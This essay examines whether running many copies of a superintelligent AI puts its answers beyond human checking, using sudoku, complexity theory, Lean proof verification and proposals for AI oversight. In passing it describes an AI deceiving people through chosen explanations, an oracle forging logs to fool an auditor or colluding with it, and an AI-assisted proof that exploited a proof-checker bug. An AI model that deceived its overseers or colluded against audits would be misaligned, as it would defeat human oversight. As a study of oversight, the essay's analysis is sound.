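# Does running many copies of a superintelligent AI put its answers beyond human checking?

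## What is the argument that a superintelligence's answers could never be checked?

A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. None exists yet, though several companies are trying to build one. Because an AI is software, whoever controls it could run thousands or millions of copies at the same time, working on one problem or on parts of it.

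Somebody would then have to decide what to do with the answers. An answer might be a mathematical proof, a drug design or a program that runs a power grid, and acting on a wrong one could do great harm. Many AI safety researchers doubt that people could tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's team on the problem, as writing in 2023 that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us".

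Leike and Sutskever were worried about how smart the AI is, and a related worry is about how many copies of it there are. A million copies would together do more thinking than any person could review, and it can seem to follow that nobody could ever check their answers.

### The argument step by step

1. A superintelligence out-thinks any person.
2. Running it as many parallel copies multiplies the thinking it does on a problem.
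3. The answer that comes out rests on all of that thinking.
4. To check an answer, people must retrace the thinking it rests on.
5. So people can never check a superintelligence's answers.

This wording is a reconstruction. No author seems to have published an argument from copies alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest. In the *IIIc. Superalignment* chapter of Situational Awareness (2024), he wrote that people "won't have any hope of understanding what our billion superintelligences are doing", except as the systems might choose to explain it, as if to a child. The number of superintelligences matters little to this argument, because Aschenbrenner compares people to first graders trying to supervise people with several doctorates, and a first grader would have the same trouble supervising just one.

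The numbers behind premise 2 get large quickly. A million copies thinking at human speed for one day do about 2,700 years of thinking between them. Premise 3 is weaker than it looks, because most of the work in a large search goes into failed attempts, and the truth of the answer need not depend on them.

Premises 1 to 3 concern how the answer was produced, so even if they are true, nothing follows from them about checking it. Premise 4 is the claim that an answer that took a large amount of thinking also takes a large amount of checking, and the argument from copies depends on it.

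### A sudoku, and three terms

Premise 4 does not hold for every kind of answer, and sudoku is a counterexample. The puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already printed. The solver fills in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Solving a hard puzzle can take an hour, but checking a finished grid takes a few minutes. The checker reads through the nine rows, columns and boxes and compares the printed digits with the original.

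The *checker* is the person, program or procedure that decides whether to accept an answer. A *certificate* is extra information, supplied with an answer, that lets the checker confirm the answer with far less work than finding it took. The filled-in grid is a certificate for the claim that the puzzle has a solution. Checking it takes the same work whether one person filled it in or a million copies of an AI did, and however many spoiled grids they threw away first. But the grid doesn't show that the puzzle has *only* one solution. To confirm that, the checker would need something else, which might be much longer.

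Checkers also make mistakes. The *false-acceptance rate* is the probability that a checker accepts a given wrong answer. If a finished grid has one wrong digit, that digit spoils its row, its column and its box, so 3 of the 27 groups are faulty. A checker who reads all 27 will always catch the error, so the false-acceptance rate is zero. A checker who reads nine groups at random will miss all three faulty ones about 28 percent of the time. The rate also depends on the wrong answer. A solver who knows that the checker reads only rows can hand in a grid with correct rows and faulty columns, and it will always pass.

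Few of the answers people would want from a superintelligence are as easy to check as a sudoku. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on generative AI in university mathematics, makes the best case for something like premise 4. It argues that AI is most useful for ill-structured modeling, unfamiliar problems and research-level reasoning, that these tasks have "no bounded check", and that verifying such work takes the full competence needed to do it. The paper gives the example of students who sincerely report that they follow mathematics they cannot use. Someone who can state the definition of a limit but not work with it may be unable to judge even a short proof that relies on it.

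Premise 4 requires much more than full competence. A mathematician who referees a paper needs to be good at the subject but does not repeat the author's two years of failed attempts. If the students' problem carries over to superintelligence, the reason is that the checker is less able than the author, and a single copy would be enough to cause it.

### Smarter copies and more copies

Premise 1 is about quality (each copy is smarter than any person) and premise 2 is about quantity (there are many copies). The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the two in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence he describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects that interact, and it improves when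 more are added or they are organized better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

A million copies of one AI are a collective, and they amount to a quality superintelligence only if each copy already was one. The blog post *The IABIED statement is not literally true* describes a case where the copies are not. It describes billions of instances of an AI about as clever as a clever person, running at a hundred times human speed, and argues that the collective would probably soon surpass humanity in science, economics and war. That collective would be a superintelligence by the usual definitions. A clever person could presumably follow any single stretch of its thinking, but there would be too much of it to retrace in full.

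Collectives do best on work that divides into parts, which bears on premise 4. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligence* page on Bostrom's idea, firms and research communities solve problems by splitting them into parts that people can pursue in parallel and verify independently, as when different engineers build different components of a space shuttle. Extra minds add less when a task does not divide. In the reading-group guide's example, ten people find a fact on the internet only a little sooner than one. So the tasks on which copies help most may well be tasks whose results can be checked piece by piece, which would weaken the argument that copies defeat checking. However, Bostrom held that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a big enough collective of ordinary minds might design a mind superior to their own.

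Discussions of quantity tend to confuse several different measures. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 paper from OpenAI, gives a much-repeated example of a superhuman model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and concludes that people could not reliably supervise the model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) raises the figure to a billion lines. Both figures measure the length of the answer, whereas premise 2 is about the thinking behind it, and a very long search can end in a very short answer.

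The number of answers is a separate problem from the difficulty of checking each one. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls exponentially while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. They expect a growing share of machine output to go unverified because checking it would cost too much. This is a serious practical problem, and running more copies would make it worse, but it would be just as serious if each answer were easy to check.

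Aschenbrenner distinguishes quality from quantity more carefully than the remark about a billion superintelligences suggests. In Situational Awareness, he expects AI assistants to help a lot with the "quantitatively" superhuman part of the problem, such as the million lines of code, because a person can confirm a bug much more easily once an assistant has flagged line 394,894 as suspicious. He is less hopeful about the "qualitatively" superhuman part, and asks the reader to imagine a model that invents quantum physics when its supervisors know only Newtonian physics.

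### Yudkowsky's version

The best-known published argument that people could not check such answers is entirely about the quality of the AI's thinking. It appears in "AGI Ruin", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The essay lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be lethal, and points 28 to 30 deal with checking.

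Point 28 is that the AI is smarter than people in whatever domain they use it, so they cannot mentally check all the possibilities it examines or foresee all the consequences of its outputs. Point 29 adds that those outputs take effect through the real world, which is huge and which people only partly understand, so people cannot tell by inspecting an output whether its effects will be good. Point 30 concerns what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, one large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. If people cannot already carry out such an act, the AI's plan for it must rely on facts they do not know, so they will not know enough to work out what the plan would do. Yudkowsky concludes that no output is both powerful enough to save the world and checkable by humans before they use it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputes this in a published reply, arguing that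 checking work is often much easier than producing it.

None of the three points mentions copies. Point 28 is the closest to premise 4 because it concerns checking the possibilities that the AI examined, but Yudkowsky argues that the AI's intelligence makes this impossible, and a single instance would be enough. The three points depend on an intelligent planner and a world that people don't fully understand. Several AIs appear later in the list, where Yudkowsky argues that they would cooperate with each other and not with people.

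Yudkowsky's standard illustration is an air conditioner. Arbital's reference page *Cognitive uncontainability* describes showing a sketch of one to someone from the 11th century. They would understand the goal of cooling a house and might suggest diverting a river past it. They would not see that the sketch was a better solution, because it relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that they have never heard of. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer makes a similar point about options that humans "could not have dreamed of". Direct examples are impossible, Conitzer adds, because a human author would have to dream them up, so Conitzer uses an analogy in which ants try to align humans with the interests of ants.

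The air conditioner example works only if, as the Arbital page states, nobody runs the machine or explains how it works. An 11th-century householder who could switch it on would feel the cold air within minutes. Yudkowsky answers that some outputs do their damage the first time anyone tries them, and that an AI that wants to deceive people can choose its explanations to that end. But the claim then covers only untested plans from an untrustworthy source, rather than all answers. The problem also does not arise in some domains. LessWrong's *strong uncontainability* acknowledges that even an arbitrarily smart player has no surprising moves in tic-tac-toe, at least as long as it cannot influence the opponent by other means.

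The claim that people cannot check a superintelligence's answers is often confused with the claim that they cannot predict a smarter system. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict such a system's specific actions. The intuition is that anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play chess as well as Deep Blue. But a spectator who could not have predicted any of the moves can still verify that the game ended in checkmate.

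### What "checked" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "checked", which can mean confirming that an answer is correct, confirming that it is safe to act on, or understanding why it works. Suppose the copies return a molecule and the claim that it blocks a certain enzyme. A laboratory can confirm the claim by putting the two together in a dish. The molecule might still be unsafe to use, because it could also destroy the liver over ten years. And chemists could establish that the molecule blocks the enzyme and is safe without understanding why it works.

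The sudoku example is about confirming that an answer is correct, while Yudkowsky's points 29 and 30 are about safety. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* raises two similar questions about the million lines of code: whether the code does what the user wanted and whether it is dangerous to run.

Understanding is the most demanding of the three. Premise 4 comes closest to it, because someone who retraces a line of thought hopes to see why the conclusion holds. But people often rely on answers they don't understand. For example, chess programs have tables, worked out backward from checkmate, that give the right move in every endgame with few enough pieces, and strong players cannot always say why the move is right. A participant in a discussion on *davidmanheim's shortform* called these tables "just plain inscrutable", though another replied that exhaustive answers are a special case.

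In some settings, people need to understand an answer as well as know that it is correct. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a superintelligence that governs people. Under the paper's theory of legitimacy, citizens must be able to judge whether they could reasonably accept the justifications for a decision, and they cannot do this if the reasoning is beyond them. The paper calls this barrier "structural, not merely technical". If that is right, good results would not make such a government legitimate. It would be strange, though, to apply the same standard to a sudoku solution or to a drug that has passed its trials.

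### Never, or not in practice

"Never" can mean that checking is impossible even with unlimited time, or only that it is impractical. Running many copies does not by itself establish the stronger claim. An AI's computation is a finite series of simple steps, and a person with enough paper and enough centuries could carry out each one. The LessWrong page on strong uncontainability allows for this but calls it a trivial sense of understanding another mind. If every copy thinks at a human level, people could also divide the work. A billion copies running for a day at a hundred times human speed do about 100 billion days of thinking, which the eight billion people now alive could go through in under two weeks if they did nothing else and never slept. Nobody would do this because of the time and effort it would take.

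Some authors argue that checking is impossible in principle. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) builds on Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given non-trivial property. The paper extends this to AIs that modify themselves and argues that no overseer can certify that such a system will keep a desired property through all its changes. Adding more AIs as overseers only moves the gap elsewhere. However, the result concerns guarantees about a system and everything it might later do. Checking a single answer is a smaller task that doesn't require such a guarantee, just as a person can check a sudoku solved by a stranger without knowing whether the stranger is reliable.

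Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" is bleak, but it makes only the weaker, practical claim. It opens with a disclaimer that none of its difficulties are impossible in principle, and supposes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. MIRI's version of the essay denies that they will manage it in the time available, with the methods they have, on a first attempt that they cannot repeat. Read in the same practical sense, premise 4 claims that for the answers people would most want from a superintelligence, no check exists that takes much less effort than redoing the work.

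## Does adding copies make an answer harder to check?

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, as it can check a completed sudoku. Quickly means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. "Is there a route through these 500 towns shorter than 10,000 kilometers?" is an NP question, because a skeptic can take the proposed route and add up the distances. If the answer is "no", there may be no short certificate that proves it.

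The definition doesn't limit how long it takes to find a certificate. For the hardest NP questions, every known method of finding one can take enormously longer than checking it. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists, but nobody has proved it. Whether one exists is the P versus NP problem, where P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. If a quick method does exist, finding a certificate wouldn't require a million copies of an AI.

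In October 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP about how slow such searches must be. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that this does not make P equal to NP. A faster search narrows the gap between finding an answer and checking it only by reducing the time needed to find it, and checking takes as long as before.

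### What a million copies buy

Suppose the right answer is b bits long, so it is one of 2^b candidates, and testing one candidate takes time t. In the worst case, one copy needs 2^b × t to find the answer, and N copies that split the candidates equally need 2^b × t / N. Someone who then wants to confirm the answer runs the same test on it once, which takes t regardless of N.

A million is about 2^20, so a million copies can search a space 20 bits larger than one copy can in the same time. A billion copies can search a space about 30 bits larger. If each copy tests a million candidates a second, the search times are roughly as follows.

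| Candidates | One copy | A million copies | Checking the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^40 | 13 days | 1 second | a millionth of a second |
| 2^60 | 37,000 years | 13 days | a millionth of a second |
| 2^80 | 38 billion years | 38,000 years | a millionth of a second |

An AI's copies would usually rule out whole families of candidates and share what they learned, rather than guess blindly like this. Even so, a single copy could produce any answer they could, given more time. It could do the work of all million copies by switching from one copy's work to the next every second and passing on their messages. This would take about a million times as long and a great deal of storage, but the answer would be the same. If people could check that answer after one copy had spent 2,700 years on it, they can check it after a million copies have spent a day.

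The copies save less time when part of the work has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup from N copies when a fraction s of the work cannot be divided:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5 percent of the work is sequential, a million copies finish just under 20 times sooner than one copy, and a billion copies are barely faster. The million copies gain about 4 bits, or doublings of speed, instead of the 20 they would gain if all the work could be done in parallel. Long proofs are partly sequential, because nobody can build on an intermediate result before knowing what it is. On such problems, much of the extra thinking in premise 2 would be waiting or duplicated effort.

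### Writing 42 as a sum of three cubes

A 2019 calculation is a real example of these proportions. Since the 1950s, mathematicians have asked which whole numbers are the sum of three cubes, with negative numbers allowed. Some, such as 4 and 5, cannot be, because of the remainders that cubes leave when divided by 9. By the spring of 2019, 42 was the only number below 100 still unsettled.

Andrew Booker of the University of Bristol and Andrew Sutherland of MIT found an answer that September. Their method used the fact that x³ + y³ is always a multiple of x + y. For each possible size d of x + y, a program looked for a number z such that 42 − z³ is a multiple of d, and then solved for x and y. Each value of d can be searched independently, so the work divides almost perfectly among many computers. Booker and Sutherland ran it on Charity Engine, a network that uses idle time on more than 500,000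 home computers. The search took over a million hours of computing, or more than a century on a single computer.

They found three numbers of 17 digits each, and these are their cubes:

- 80,435,758,145,817,515³ = 520,412,211,582,497,361,738,652,718,463,552,780,369,306,583,065,875
- 12,602,123,297,335,631³ = 2,001,387,454,481,788,542,313,426,390,100,466,780,457,779,044,591
- 80,538,738,812,075,974³ = 522,413,599,036,979,150,280,966,144,853,653,247,149,764,362,110,424

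The first two cubes add up to a number that ends in 110,466. The third cube ends in 110,424, and their earlier digits are all the same, so the difference is 42. A computer does the calculation in far less than a second, and a patient person could do it by hand in an afternoon.

A skeptic can check the answer without knowing anything about the home computers, which were all running copies of one program. A faulty computer could have missed a solution, but it could not have made a wrong answer add up to 42. As with the sudoku grid, though, the certificate shows only that a solution exists. To confirm a claim that no smaller solution exists, a skeptic might have had to repeat much of the search. Premise 4 is nearly true of that claim.

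### The best move in chess

For some questions, nobody knows a short certificate even when the answer is "yes". The standard example is whether a chess move is the best one. A move wins if the player has a response to every reply the opponent could make, then to every reply after that, and so on until checkmate. The copies could provide a complete plan containing all these responses. But if the opponent has 30 legal replies each time and the game lasts 40 more moves, the plan has to cover 30^40 lines of play, or about 10^59.

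An ordinary chessboard has a fixed number of positions, so complexity theorists study the game on a board of n by n squares, with more pieces as the board grows. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that playing this game perfectly takes time that grows exponentially with n, at least without the rule that declares a draw after 50 moves with no capture or pawn move. Their proof does not rule out short certificates for winning moves, but nobody has found any. If they existed, every question a computer can answer in exponential time would be in NP, which few researchers believe. Philosophy may present a similar problem, if a sound argument is one that has a reply to every objection, and to every objection to the reply.

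For questions like this, the number of copies matters in practice. If a million copies took a year to find the move, a checker with no better method would also need a million copies and a year to confirm it. But the checker would have the same amount of work if one copy had found the move alone in a million years. The question itself makes the answer hard to check, and adding copies only makes it possible to answer harder questions of this kind within someone's lifetime.

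### A proof found by 10,000 agents

The program that found the three cubes followed a fixed procedure, but premise 4 is about thinking. In September 2026 OpenAI published the first famous result that a very large group of AI agents reached by reasoning. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

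According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. On this problem alone, the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading it all nonstop would take a person more than 700 years.

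OpenAI had set some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to find a breakdown, and from time to time it passed the most useful ideas between groups. The correctness of the published proof doesn't depend on what the unsuccessful groups wrote, so nobody had to read their work to check it. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into a formal language called Lean and verifying it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this formal check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

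The 17 hours also illustrate Amdahl's law. If translation has to follow discovery and always takes 17 hours, no number of extra agents could have cut the 105-hour total by more than a factor of about six.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math" and the rules of logic. A formal proof includes every step down to the axioms, even those that an ordinary published proof leaves for an expert to fill in, so it has far too many steps to check by hand.

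A person or AI writing a proof in Lean can leave out steps by citing a known theorem from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, or by giving a command that makes Lean search for the missing step. Lean turns all this into a complete proof, which a smaller program at its core, the kernel, checks from beginning to end. In Lean's logic, a form of type theory, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel works out the object's type and rejects the proof if that type does not match the statement.

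The kernel's decision depends only on the proof it receives, not on who wrote it or how many attempts failed first. Its checking time depends on the proof's length and how much calculation the steps involve. Proofs have become much longer since AIs began to write them. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took a team led by Hales around 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's models produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Some of this length is unnecessary. The company Math Inc. generated about 500,000 lines for a theorem on packing spheres in 24 dimensions and later cut them to about 200,000.

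A kernel can have bugs, so its false-acceptance rate is not exactly zero. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the disproof, produced with AI assistance, exploited a bug in how Lean's kernel handled certain nested definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a false statement and reported the bug, and Lean's developers released a fix an hour later. Mathematicians can guard against such bugs by running the same proof through several kernels written by different people.

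### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The longest proof so far is of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, a function that encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis states that the function's zeros all lie on a single line, apart from those at the negative even numbers, which are easy to explain. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as Lean code with a four-page note and no paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the code has 17.4 million lines, and written versions of the proof had run to more than 250,000 pages.

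Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean. The post lists four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Does it prove the formal statement and not some other? Could the proof be exploiting a bug in the kernel?

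The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued the day after the release, answers all four in the proof's favor. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code and got identical results. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages also accepted the proof. They ran on an exported, data-only copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with them. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

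Andrew Sutherland, who had worked on the three cubes, was one of the people who ran these checks, and he gives the running times in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The exported proof takes up 62 gigabytes. Con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another checker, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes on 80. A third checker at first failed to finish 5 of the 175,187 files because they exceeded its step limit, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most laptops have, but a university department could easily afford it.

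Alpöge had worked with Claude for months. On the day of the release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which was written by a human and not in Lean. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Although nobody had read the 17 million lines, by the next day mathematicians had far more reason to trust them than Masullo's draft.

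The influential proposal *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (2025) had used this theorem as an example of what people could not supervise. In the example, a mediocre mathematician oversees an AI that claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis in a novel way. Kim, Yi and colleagues write that humans "can neither provide a golden proof process nor foresee its risks". They were right that nobody would have a correct proof to compare it with, but the check did not require one, and a mediocre mathematician with a big enough computer could have run it.

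The rest of Kim and colleagues' concern still holds. They want to train a superintelligence to follow human values as well as to be competent, and no kernel can test whether an action conforms to human values. A valid proof can also come in files that are unsafe to open. Before Buzzard tested Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His computer then ran out of memory, and he could not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes.

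### Whether it is the right statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. The Xena post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

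This slip would do no harm, because a sound kernel would reject any proof of a false statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If a missing word made the theorem apply to no numbers, it would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a single line of Lean. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function ordinarily has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. The line also relies on Mathlib's definitions of the zeta function and the complex numbers, which rely on many others. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), a paper from the year before the proof, records that Mathlib's contributors had already settled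 all this, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have changed the statement to fit the proof.

Other statements take far more reading. At the time of the Xena post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize problems, needed over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that an AI wrote, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code had proved it. This is reasonable, because a mistake in the definition of one group would probably make the list wrong and the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence than reading the definitions.

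Sometimes the formal statement is correct but differs from the theorem in the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code did not state the main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main formal theorem is a narrower corollary. Someone who saw only that the paper "came with a Lean proof" could easily have thought that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture itself.

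Software can reduce this work to reading one short file. The package *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, listed in Lean's public package index, Reservoir, concerns a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Alpöge had disproved the conjecture. The package puts the formal statement in its own file and uses a tool to confirm that the much longer proof establishes exactly that statement from the three standard axioms, so a person has to read only the statement file. The tool works less well when the solver supplies part of the statement. According to Reservoir, many questions of this type can be gamed. For instance, a solver asked to find a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis could give the Riemann hypothesis itself.

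All of this requires that someone can state the question formally. Mathematicians usually can, but AI findings in biology, such as what a newly discovered enzyme does in a cell, have no comparable formal statement for a kernel to check.

### Proofs that nobody has understood yet

Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, even when it is stated correctly and has a valid proof. For example, OpenAI's October release included a proof, with Lean code, of the Unique Games conjecture, which was one of the most important open questions in complexity theory. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains the conjecture roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that no human seemed to have understood this proof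 yet, and that the same was true of nearly all the others released.

Aaronson quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and she had to ask GPT-6 Astra to collect claims scattered across the text. The proof relies on a completely new kind of error-correcting code, which she called "some alien craziness". She also thought there was a lot to learn from it.

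Without the Lean code, she and her colleagues would have had to work through such a paper just to find out whether the theorem was true. In its release notes, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that some results without Lean code "could have issues", and by mid-November it had retracted three of those papers because of a sign error. Because the Unique Games proof had Lean code, researchers could take the theorem as settled and read the proof to understand it.

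This has changed the order in which mathematicians work. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about the field, observes that mathematicians now use a Lean proof to claim a theorem before anyone has written up a proof that others can follow. Torres likewise says that, for the Riemann hypothesis, the checks show that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas from the code will take years.

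A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a forecast that people will eventually read these proofs, fix them where necessary and write enlightening versions, all of which "will take time". AI may shorten the wait. According to the same post, a researcher asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. That version is easier to read, but it is ordinary prose that Lean has not checked, so readers must judge for themselves whether each explanation matches what the code proves.

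## What would it take for every answer to come with a short justification?

A proof checker such as Lean works only on questions that someone has stated formally. For other questions, several people have proposed that an AI should give a *justification* with every answer, meaning a formal or informal argument for it. People would act on the answer only if they could follow the argument.

### An AI that works like a map program

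An early version of this idea comes from a 2011 exchange between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. They disagreed about the value of research at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. They agreed to publish their call and follow-up emails under the heading *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

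Karnofsky described a superhuman AI that works like Google Maps. The user enters a goal, and the program returns instructions for reaching it, along with tools for viewing the intermediate and final results. The program never carries out the instructions itself. The user can add constraints, much as a driver can ask for a route along a certain road, and the program revises its instructions.

Karnofsky later wrote this out as a few lines of code. The program goes through a list of possible actions. For each action, a prediction function estimates what would happen, and a utility function scores the outcome by how well it fits what the user wants. The program reports the action with the highest score, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions. A million copies could divide up the list without making the report longer. Karnofsky thought that only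 the prediction function would need abilities beyond those of current humans and computers.

Tallinn replied that the prediction function was the part that worried him, calling it "a rug" with all the potential issues swept under it. He meant side effects, such as an AI taking over extra resources to make its predictions or giving manipulative answers. Karnofsky answered that people estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and that a computer could do the same by plain calculation.

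Tallinn's complaint also applies to checking, even if Karnofsky was right about side effects. A driver can compare the route on the screen with the road outside. But if an AI recommends an economic policy and its display shows low unemployment ten years later, the display comes from the same prediction function as the recommendation. The display can help users notice that the plan leads somewhere they don't want to go, but it can't show them that the prediction is wrong.

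Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2008 about oracles, AIs that only answer questions. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, he wrote that clever proposals for avoiding the hard problems of AI safety tend to contain the same problems, "concealed in Step 2 of the proposal". In Karnofsky's program, Step 2 is the prediction.

### A rationale for every answer

In an online discussion of oracles, one participant asked whether it would help to have a detailed rationale for everything the oracle said. Another replied that this could mean two things, and gave the example of asking for a microbe that makes healthy bacon. The oracle could supply the microbe's genome and a document explaining how the microbe works and why it is good at making bacon. Even if the document were entirely true, the reader would still not know what else the microbe does. Alternatively, the oracle could list every design it considered,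 why it rejected each one, and the procedure that produced the list. People could never check that much information.

Under premise 4, people have to retrace the full record, which grows with the number of copies. The document about bacon doesn't grow, but it supports too narrow a claim. The user needs to know both that the microbe makes bacon and that it does nothing harmful. A justification for both has to rule out every kind of harm, so it may not be short.

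The first participant then suggested an independent auditor, a program that would read the oracle's logs and answer questions about them at any level of detail. The other objected that an oracle might produce logs that fool a simple auditor, and that an auditor clever enough to notice this might cooperate with the oracle.

### Scoring an argument step by step

Tor Økland Barstad's *Alignment with argument-networks and assessment-predictions* proposes that an AI lay out a long argument as a network of small steps, so that people can read it in pieces. Each step is either an assumption or a single inference, and the conclusion of one step can serve as an assumption in others. A reviewer judges whether the conclusion of one step follows, preferably without knowing the argument's final conclusion. For example, someone reviewing part of a proof that P equals NP would not have to form an opinion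 on whether P equals NP.

Real networks would be too big for people to review in full. Barstad proposes having other AI systems predict how reviewers would judge each step, and testing some of those predictions against real reviewers. A scoring function then combines the predictions into a score for the whole network. It could give more weight to reviewers who are hard to fool, and reject any step that doesn't fit a short list of approved patterns, such as "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, therefore Socrates is mortal".

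To test whether the scores are reliable, Barstad would have AIs compete to build high-scoring networks for contradictory conclusions. If a network arguing that P equals NP and a network arguing that it doesn't both score well, the scoring function is unreliable. Barstad calls this "wiggle room". A commenter pointed out that a function with no wiggle room could still be consistently wrong, and Barstad agreed that the test was necessary but not sufficient. He argued that a function that is wrong about a few chosen topics and right about everything else would have to be more complicated than one that is right about everything. Strict limits on the function's length should therefore favor functions that are right about everything.

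That is plausible for deliberately planted mistakes, but less convincing for mistakes people make naturally, because a simple function that follows human judgment will reproduce them. The same commenter objected that reviewers may lack the expertise to judge a step without realizing it.

Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. If each approved step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an argument with 1,000 steps has only about a 37 percent chance of containing no errors. Barstad's scoring could allow for this by giving higher scores to conclusions that several separate chains of steps support.

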